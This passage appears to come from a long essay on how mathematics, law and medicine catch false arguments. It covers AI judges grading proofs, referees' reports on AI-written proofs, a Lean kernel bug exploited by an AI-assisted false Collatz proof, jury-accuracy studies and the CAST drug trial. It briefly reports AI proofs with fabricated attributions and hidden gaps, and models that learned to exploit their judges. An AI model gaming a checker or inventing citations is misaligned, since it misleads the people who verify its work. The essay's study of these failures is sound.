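Judging whether a proof is sound is much harder. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7%. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

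The next table shows three of those judges. The shares of sound proofs for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from their overall pass rates.

| AI judge | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 23 |

The last column resembles a truth advantage, except that the "false" side is mostly bad proofs of true theorems. The judge can't spot these from a suspicious conclusion and has to find the gap in the reasoning, without a critic to point it out as there would be in a debate.

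DeepSeek-V3's pass rate (72.2%) was the closest to the experts', but it passed some proofs they rejected and rejected some they passed, and these errors partly cancel out in the total. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, and too strict in complex analysis, where experts let standard steps pass without comment. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme hardly changed its agreement with the experts.

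*Beyond Benchmarks* reports more favourable results. When GPT-5.4 graded three models' proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, its totals were within one percentage point of the final scores. But on the same proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 66% when the final score was 47%. GPT-5.4 is newer than the judges in QEDBench, which may explain part of its success. However, the Olympiad has only six problems, and the people who settled the final scores were reviewing grades that AI models had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

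### What referees find in AI-written proofs

Mathematicians used to be able to screen papers quickly. Someone who misused standard notation or seemed not to know the basic results had probably not proved a famous conjecture, and an editor could often tell within a page. A polished paper was also some evidence of a competent author. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who works with AI systems, has pointed out that this screening no longer works, because a language model writes fluently whether or not it has an argument.

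First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The first round, described in *First Proof* (February 2026), had no formal grading scheme. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that it first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but later concluded that it was wrong.

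In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts refereed 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three people read each solution. The editors judged 5 essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They rejected the other 22, though three of those might have become proofs after major work.

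At least two of the 22 solutions argued for a false answer, and the referees rejected both. More often, a solution argued for the right conclusion but failed at the hardest step. The referees repeatedly saw solutions that worked out routine steps in great detail but passed over the difficult one as a "standard argument", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. One solution deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem. That person knew the paper contained no such theorem, but most readers would have had to check.

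Some errors were much subtler. One solution to a problem about random processes cited a real result as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of probability zero). The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that exception. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing the error.

In another solution, to a problem about matroids, the unproved "fact" was probably true. The referees spent a long time trying to prove it before the editors rejected the solution. A solution to a third problem took a correct approach, but a referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair it.

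Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found the same pattern on a small scale in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026). They examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote for three of the first-round problems. Every proof relied on an important claim that the model had not justified, but they could not confirm that any citation was invented. Software that looked for phrases such as "well-known" and passed the suspicious ones to an AI judge caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the others, the model had typically applied a real theorem or formula where it does not hold, with no warning phrase to search for.

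The referees' reports also support Tao's point. The referees called one of the rejected matroid solutions generally lucid, although it lacked the crucial step, and thought a correct solution in topology was too badly written to publish. The quality of the writing would not have led a reader to the right verdict in either case.

A third round in October 2026 introduced a penalty for wrong answers. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and submitting nothing scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the score therefore accounts for the work of reading an incorrect proof. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that calls several AI models,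 solved nine, and an entry built on a model with downloadable weights solved none.

AI systems are therefore producing fewer bad proofs, at least in the best cases, but finding the remaining ones takes no less work than before. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten solutions for $36. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the five systems' work, even though the longest human solution to these problems was only 12 pages.

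Academic conferences face the same imbalance, but they don't have thirty experts for every ten problems. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. For 2027, it had publicly listed 1,665 by November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions, makes them public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

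These rules ration referees' time and put authors' reputations at risk. The video partly replaces good writing as a sign that the author understands the proof, since explaining a proof aloud is harder for someone who doesn't understand it. None of the rules makes a proof easier to check, and an author who sincerely believes a flawed proof can still explain it well.

### What a proof assistant checks

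The other response is to have computers check proofs. Proof assistants are older than language models, and mathematicians first turned to them when human refereeing failed. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid used to stack oranges. The proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a formal language, which took until 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

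In Lean, the proof assistant that most recent AI work uses, the author states the theorem in a formal language and then builds a proof, often with the help of programs that search for the steps. The kernel, a small program, then checks whether every step follows by fixed rules, regardless of who or what found it. If a search program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so a reader has to trust only the kernel and not the much larger software around it. The kernel also rejects a proof that skips the hard part by appealing to a "standard argument".

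People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version states that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* greater than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "greater than *N*", the statement becomes trivially true, because *p* = 3 always works. The kernel would correctly accept that one-line proof, but it would not prove the conjecture. A reader must also check the definitions the statement uses and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions.

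The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were real, but the model had found them in existing papers that the keeper of the list did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a milder case, First Proof's referees found a solution that followed a published paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it.

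Writing formal proofs used to be too slow for most purposes. In 2008, Hales estimated that formalizing one textbook page usually took about a week. AI has made the work much faster, though unevenly. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 could produce Lean proofs for only 17% of 41 recent research results in one test that *Beyond Benchmarks* reports. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof.

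Four days after that release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. It also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. About 216 of the 372 papers had no complete Lean proof and still depended on human readers to check them.

### A false proof that passed the checker

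The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. From 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

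The proof relied on a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. A checker that accepts a contradiction can be made to accept any statement, so the problem had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day, according to the post-mortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

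Nanoda failed because of a separate bug, which its developer had fixed about a week before. An up-to-date copy rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because part of it is translated from the official code. A second checker therefore adds protection only to the extent that its authors worked independently and its users keep it current. Even then, both can fail, and Lean's release notes record a later false proof that the kernel and nanoda both accepted.

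An honest mathematician's mistake is very unlikely to match a flaw in the checking software. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept is more dangerous, much like the models that learned to exploit their judges while training on mathematics problems. According to Lean's July 2026 release notes, another researcher had found a separate kernel bug that same month with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Lean's developers suggested that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs. The same ability also helps protect the checker, because a dishonest prover can no longer use a flaw once someone has reported it.

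Three months later, Lean accepted an equally surprising result that was correct. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts. Under the hypothesis, even the best method's running time grows at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*), for some fixed δ above zero. The refutation gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than that for every such δ, however small.

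The kernel accepted both proofs, but the difference between them became clear when people analysed them. The Collatz disproof reduced to a contradiction unrelated to the Collatz conjecture. The refutation of the hypothesis led other researchers to post simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published its own refutation. A machine-checked proof is now very strong evidence for a surprising theorem, and a second proof that people can follow guards against the errors that remain.

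### The subject and the way it is written

Mathematics resists false conclusions partly because its terms have exact definitions, no hidden evidence can turn up later, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. These features explain why mathematicians eventually agreed about Kempe's flawed proof and Voevodsky's false theorem, but they did not make agreement quick. Ordinary mathematical prose leaves out most of the steps of a proof. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a "striking difference" between proof as mathematicians define it and proof as they use it.

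Much of mathematics' practical advantage therefore comes from writing arguments in a form that any person or machine can check. Without that, a careful reader is less able to spot a flaw in a plausible proof than the subject's reputation suggests. The best AI judge in QEDBench passed 38% of flawed proofs, so a judge can have every step on the page and still miss the error.

Machine checking would achieve much less in other subjects. A lawyer could write a case in Lean, which could confirm that guilt follows if the witness saw the defendant at the door, but not that the witness saw him. The argument that educated medieval Europeans believed in a flat Earth would fail in Lean, because a few writers and some maps do not logically imply what most people thought. But the correct account would fail too, since it also rests on a limited number of surviving texts. Historians and courts have to accept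 conclusions that their evidence only makes probable, and a checker that rejected all such conclusions would not help them tell true ones from false ones.

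## Law: mock trials and court records

Suppose a driver is on trial for manslaughter after a fatal crash. The court has to decide how fast the car was going, whether the driver saw the red light, and whether driving like that was reckless. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* uses a similar case to show that "true" means different things in different parts of a verdict. Findings about the car's speed and what the driver saw are true or false whatever the court decides, although the court can only infer what the driver saw. Recklessness is a legal standard, so an answer about it can be correct only within a particular body of law. It is therefore clear what it means to defend a false claim about the speed, but a claim about the law can be false only if the law has a right answer.

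### Questions of law

In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950), Llewellyn argued that disputed points of law usually have several right answers. He listed 28 pairs of opposing canons (accepted maxims for interpreting statutes) and cited authority for both sides of each pair. For example, one canon requires courts to give effect to every word of a statute, while its opposite lets them ignore words that the legislature inserted by mistake or that contradict the rest. Courts have just as much freedom with precedent. In one day's opinions from a good state court, Llewellyn counted 26 ways of handling it, all of which he considered legitimate.

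The pairs are less contradictory than they look, because many consist of a rule and its exception. For example, courts follow a statute's plain language unless the result would be absurd. A lawyer who relies on the exception still has to convince the judge that the result would be absurd. Llewellyn himself thought that a canon persuades only when the reading it supports makes sense of the situation. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court sees so clearly which reading makes sense that choosing the authorities is almost automatic.

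The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases nearly always have one right answer. He often discussed the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The will was valid, and the statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, while the dissenters would have applied the statute as written. Dworkin thought both groups were arguing about what the law already required. On his view, the right answer is the one that best fits past legal decisions and gives them the best moral justification. Judges may never agree on it, but their disagreement does not show that no right answer exists.

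Scholars in the critical legal studies movement, which began in the 1970s, replied that past decisions rest on conflicting principles, so a skilled lawyer can make a respectable case for either result. This is implausible as a claim about all law. The American constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and no lawyer could persuade a court that a 20-year-old qualifies. H. L. A. Hart had already proposed a middle position in the 1950s. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may not settle whether roller skates are allowed, in which case the judge has to choose.

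Dworkin's view implies that an advocate can win a hard case with a false claim about the law, although nobody can prove that this has happened. On Hart's view, neither answer about the roller skates is false until a court rules. An experimenter can therefore measure a truth advantage on easy legal questions, such as exam questions, but not on the ones lawyers find most arguable.

### Which disputes reach a court

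Reading court decisions makes the law look more arguable than it is, because people rarely pay for a trial when both sides can predict the result. George Priest and Benjamin Klein modelled this in 1984. In their model, negligence disputes, for example, are placed on a scale of how careless the defendant was, and the legal standard is a point on that scale. Each side estimates, with some error, where their dispute falls. They go to trial if the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning higher than the defendant does, by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial. If a trial would cost the two sides £30,000 more in total than a settlement, and £100,000 is at stake, the plaintiff's estimate has to be more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

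Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show why the two sides' predictions differ more in close cases. A plaintiff who thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard expects a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate of the case is one standard deviation lower puts that chance at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If their estimates are instead two and three standard deviations below the standard, they put the chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides have equal amounts at stake and predict very accurately, plaintiffs should win about half of the trials, whatever the law is.

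Later evidence supports the selection much better than the even split. According to Klerman and Lee, nearly all studies find that plaintiffs win some share other than 50%, though the share is close to half where few cases go to trial. Experts who reviewed the files of American medical malpractice claims found that 10% of the claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Defendants seem to have settled the claims they expected to lose, so weak claims were overrepresented at trial. Courtroom disagreement therefore probably makes the law look more arguable than it is, but win rates do not show by how much.

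### Opposing lawyers and neutral investigators

Most disputes at trial also involve facts. In the adversarial procedure of English-speaking countries, each side's lawyers find and present the evidence that helps their client. In the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared the two in experiments, which they collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975).

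In the experiment they considered most important, students decided whether a man in a tavern brawl had defended himself lawfully. They heard 25 facts in his favour and 25 against. Either one person read all 50, or two people read one side each. Half the students had first heard about similar cases, most of them unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. These students found the man guilty more often when one person presented everything than when two people shared the task. Among the other students, the procedure made no significant difference. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the book in 1977, suggested that people discount what a partisan tells them but are less critical of someone they think is neutral.

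The experiment does not show that opposing advocates lead to more accurate verdicts, because it had no correct verdict to compare them with. As Damaska objected, the students who followed their bias may have been right. The students also had no reason to doubt the 50 facts, so the experiment did not test whether opposing advocates help a judge to recognise a false claim.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a stabbing case. The students bought facts at rising prices and chose which to pass on to the judge. Some expected to earn more if their client won, while others were told to help the judge decide fairly. Other law students had rated every fact beforehand, which gave the researchers something closer to ground truth. They could control how much of the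 evidence favoured each side and compare that with what reached the judge.

| Evidence found (first side–second side) | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan for the first side, neutral opponent | Two opposing partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 | About 50–50 |
| 25–75 | About 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | Not a separate condition | 88–12 | Not a separate condition |

A partisan lawyer facing a neutral one always made the client's case look stronger than it was. Having a partisan lawyer on the other side as well corrected this when the evidence was evenly balanced, but not when it favoured one side. Partisan lawyers with the weaker case bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers in the same position, and reported mostly the favourable ones.

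Lind and colleagues point out that this extra effort compensates for bad luck if the first evidence found is unrepresentative. If the evidence is representative, the effort only makes the weaker side look better. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave this way, since a busy lawyer with a hopeless case might settle it and work on another, while the students had only one case each.

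Partisan lawyers can also change the evidence without anyone intending to lie. In each of two experiments that Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar published in 1980, about 50 students watched a film of a fight and then talked to another student playing a lawyer. A week later, the witnesses testified about what they had seen. Those interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client, and the slant affected people who judged the case without seeing the film. But partisans who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own client.

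The film showed what had happened, and competition moved the judges' conclusions away from it. A witness's memory can change, unlike the verified quotations in the debates about hidden stories. Damaska had warned that witnesses may fill gaps in their memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later sincerely remember it that way. In many continental systems, preparing a witness comes close to being a crime.

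Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues (2000) tested whether the procedure used in a dispute affects how often a hidden fact is exposed. In their mock disputes, one party knew something that should have made them lose. The person deciding the dispute asked all the questions in the inquisitorial version, and the parties asked them in the adversarial version. The inquisitorial version exposed the secret more often and led to more accurate decisions when the other party had no idea what it might be, but the adversarial version did better on both measures when the other party had some idea.

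Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined the disputes in which the hidden fact never came out. The economist Hyun Song Shin had predicted that when one party knew more than the other, adversarial procedure would still do better than inquisitorial procedure, because the judge could hold that party's silence against them. In the results published in 2004, inquisitorial decisions were more accurate. Adversarial deciders were also more likely to split the disputed amount equally.

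*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) uses a model to suggest that the better procedure also depends on how the evidence is distributed. Its adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while its inquisitorial court averages a sample. Suppose ten witnesses estimate a car's speed. Nine say between 28 and 32 miles an hour, averaging 30, and one says 70. In the adversarial court, the two sides would call the witnesses who said 28 and 70, and a court that split the difference would settle on 49. An inquisitorial court that averaged all ten would get 34. If the estimates had been spread evenly around 30, both methods would have given 30. But the parties often know more than the court, which can outweigh this disadvantage of the adversarial procedure, and in the model neither procedure is always better.

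None of these experiments compares real legal systems. Continental trials also have opposing lawyers, who can suggest evidence and question witnesses after the judge has finished. Diamond and Zeisel therefore thought that the inquisitorial versions in Thibaut and Walker's book were sometimes closer to parody, and that the best procedure might lie between the extremes.

Advocates may also come to believe the side they were given, so a lawyer who defends a false account may be sincere. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) randomly assigned law students to sides in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes the students overestimated their own side's chances, and an attempt to correct the bias did not remove it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review, suggests that an adversarial role also distorts how people interpret evidence.

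### How often verdicts are wrong

Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so researchers estimate error rates indirectly. One way is to compare jury verdicts with the verdicts judges would have given. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 American criminal trials how they would have decided the case. The National Center for State Courts did the same in 2000 and 2001 for 290 trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and the Phoenix area. The table leaves out trials where the jury could not agree.

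| Jury's verdict and judge's opinion | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both guilty | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both not guilty | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquitted, judge would have convicted | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicted, judge would have acquitted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed about 80% of the time in the first study and 77% in the second. If they had reached guilty verdicts at their actual rates but without regard to the case, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

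*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) estimates accuracy from how often judge and jury agree, without assuming that the judge is right. Suppose each is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For 77% agreement, *p* is ½(1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)), or about 87%. The same calculation gives 89% for the older study. An accuracy of 13% would also produce 77% agreement, and Spencer chose the higher value.

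The weakest assumption is that judge and jury err independently. They hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both, and their agreement would then raise the estimate of their accuracy. Spencer therefore considers 87% an upper limit on the juries' accuracy, provided that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. The limit also applies only to the 290 trials, which were not a random sample even of trials in the four areas.

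Using a more detailed model that included ratings of how strong the evidence was, Spencer estimated that these juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones. That gives the prosecution a truth advantage of 61 percentage points. The rates also imply that, of 100 defendants, about 27 were innocent and juries convicted seven of them, while 73 were guilty and juries acquitted ten, so about a tenth of convictions would be wrong. These figures are rough, and the 25% has a standard error of 7 points. The model also infers guilt from the verdicts and ratings, so it can misclassify defendants when the evidence misled everyone.

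A verdict can be correct under the law but wrong about what happened, as when a jury acquits a guilty defendant because the prosecution could not prove the crime. *The American Jury* and its successor cannot separate these two kinds of correctness. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) defines a correct verdict in the legal sense. It applies the statistics of exam marking to the verdicts of 1,318 adults on five short written cases, and infers the correct verdict for each case from the pattern of answers. The results matched the judge's instructions on the law, but the method could not reveal a case in which the evidence was false.

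Samuel Gross and three colleagues (2014) used later exonerations instead, in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*. Of 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117, or 1.6%. That figure underestimates the rate of false convictions, because lawyers and courts examine a case most closely while the prisoner faces execution. More than a third of the prisoners had left death row for a lesser sentence, after which few people kept looking for mistakes.

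Gross and colleagues used a method from medical research that accounts for patients who drop out before a study ends. They followed each prisoner only while the death sentence was in force and calculated the rate of exoneration for each year under that sentence. They estimated that at least 4.1% of prisoners would have been exonerated if all had stayed under threat of execution for 21 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

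This estimate assumes that prisoners who left death row were at least as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues thought this likely, because courts and governors may be more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt. Exoneration is also an imperfect measure of innocence, since some exonerated prisoners may be guilty and some innocent prisoners never find the evidence they need. Gross and colleagues called the estimate conservative because they expected the second group to be larger. The estimate cannot be applied to other crimes. Police are under unusual pressure to find a culprit in murders that lead to death sentences, and most other convictions come from guilty pleas that nobody examines closely afterwards.

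### Language models as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide an invented appeal in a war crimes case, which 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic, and some changed whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent had no noticeable effect on them. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 applied the law correctly more often than federal judges had in a dispute over which state's rules governed a car accident.

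These models were therefore hard to sway with sympathy for the side with the weaker legal case. But the arguments were fixed in advance, so no advocate could search for one that worked. When persuaders could keep trying, as with the exam questions used by Tan and colleagues, models gave up right answers in law about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Those questions have agreed answers, so a model that resists pressure on them may still be easy to persuade in a case like *Riggs v. Palmer*.

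### Evidence, disclosure and the burden of proof

Some rules of evidence make false accounts harder to defend by keeping out claims that the other side could not test. Under the rule against hearsay, a witness usually cannot repeat what an absent person said to prove that it was true, because nobody can cross-examine that person. Other rules have the opposite effect. An American court may exclude a weapon that the police found in an illegal search, which protects privacy but makes a false claim of innocence easier to maintain. Continental courts exclude less evidence, so Damaska thought they probably get somewhat more information, though it may be less reliable. Cross-examination can expose a false account, but a skilled lawyer can also use it to make an accurate witness look confused.

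Disclosure rules deal with selective evidence more directly. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, American prosecutors have had to give the defence important evidence that favours the accused. Without such a rule, jurors would have to be suspicious enough to allow for evidence the prosecution left out. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that people in laboratory games were too trusting of senders who withheld information. They gradually became less trusting when they were told after each round what the sender had hidden, but jurors usually hear only one case and get no such feedback. The rule is hard to enforce, because a defence lawyer cannot demand a document she does not know exists.

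The burden of proof determines which false conclusion is easier to defend. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence only has to leave reasonable doubt and need not offer its own account. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, the opposing lawyers made evidence that was 75% on one side look 64% on that side. A judge who needed only a bare majority would still have decided for the stronger side, but one who required 70% would not.

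How a court explains the standard also matters. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and found that the definitions of key legal terms consistently affected verdicts. Juries may also apply the standard more strictly than judges. When the two disagreed in the American studies, usually the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. Spencer estimated that juries convicted a smaller share of innocent defendants than the judges would have.

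In most civil cases the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the law treats mistakes in favour of either side as about equally bad. In English libel law, however, a publisher who defends a damaging statement as true must prove it, which is why a historian sued by David Irving had to defend her account of his work in court. This rule makes false accusations harder to defend, but also true ones for which the evidence has disappeared.

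## Medicine: clinical trials and wrong advice

A court must decide on the evidence it has, but medical researchers can often gather new evidence by running a trial. They need trials because a treatment can fail even when everything doctors know about the body suggests it should work.

How easily an error can be found depends on the question. Anyone can check a claim about what the medical literature says by reading the paper it cites. To find out whether a treatment works on average, researchers have to compare many patients who received it with many who did not, which can take years but usually produces an answer. Nobody may ever find out what was wrong with a particular patient. If a doctor diagnoses a viral infection and the patient recovers within a week, the recovery barely tests the diagnosis, because the patient would probably have recovered from a mild bacterial infection too.

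### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a convincing argument for giving certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat could trigger a chaotic rhythm in the heart's main pumping chambers, the usual cause of these deaths. Drugs such as flecainide stopped the extra beats. In a 1983 study, *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy*, one injection suppressed them completely in all 35 patients for between an hour and a day. It seemed to follow that the drugs would prevent deaths.

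Many American doctors prescribed such drugs for this purpose, although no trial had shown that they saved lives. American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. By then, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug, and only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed were randomly assigned to continue with a drug or receive a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients received flecainide or the similar drug encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months, when the drugs appeared to have multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval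 1.6 to 4.5). In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). In 1992 the researchers stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, because of extra deaths.

Doctors wrongly assumed that removing a warning sign would remove the danger. Flecainide and encainide slow the electrical signals that make the heart beat, and in damaged heart muscle this can start the rhythms doctors hoped to prevent. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to the scarring and poor blood supply that remain after a heart attack.

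Few doctors could have discovered this from their own patients. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would have expected 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference small enough to be easily hidden by chance. At the placebo rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died instead of 63. The roughly 37 extra deaths looked like the others, so even in the trial nobody could say which deaths the drugs had caused.

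A critic in 1986 could have pointed out that the conclusion did not follow, but the evidence to show that it was false did not exist yet.

Advocates can also apply the result of a sound trial too broadly. According to the two reviews that discuss heart disease more widely, guidelines later extended the warning about flecainide to people with many other heart conditions, whom CAST had not tested. The lack of testing does not make the drug safe for them. The newer evidence includes a retrospective review of 348 patients that found no increase in deaths, but such a review is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

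### How often trials overturn accepted practice

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or using an older treatment. *A decade of reversal* (2013), a survey led by the oncologist Vinay Prasad, looked for reversals in ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* and counted only randomised trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same for cancer journals.

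| Survey | Studies of a medical practice | Studies of an established practice | Reversals | Reversals as a share of established practices tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Researchers are more likely to test a practice that they already doubt, and leading journals are more likely to publish surprising results, so it would be wrong to conclude that 40% of what doctors do is useless. Apart from the reversals, the same survey found 138 articles (38%) that confirmed the established practice, and the rest were inconclusive. The share of reversals varies widely between the surveys, and it is unclear why. The two later surveys excluded reversals that a systematic review contradicted, but this removed only 19 cases from one and four from the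 other.

Some of the reversals resemble CAST. When bowel cancer had spread to the liver, doctors used to deliver chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery so that more of the drug would reach the tumours. A later review found that the tumours responded better, but in a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with this method and 14.8 months with an ordinary drip. Stroke guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused skin problems and other harm.

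Other reversals are less secure. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found confirming systematic reviews for only 53% of their reversals. Their list includes a trial of annual mammograms for women in their forties, in which breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group. The confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled out a large one. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors, recommended that women start screening at 40. An advocate who cited the trial as proof that early screening fails would be citing a true result that does not support that conclusion.

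Established practices can be reversed partly because many never had strong evidence. *The reversal of cardiology practices* notes that only 11% of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines were based on the highest grade of evidence, while 48% were based on the lowest.

### How trials limit selective evidence

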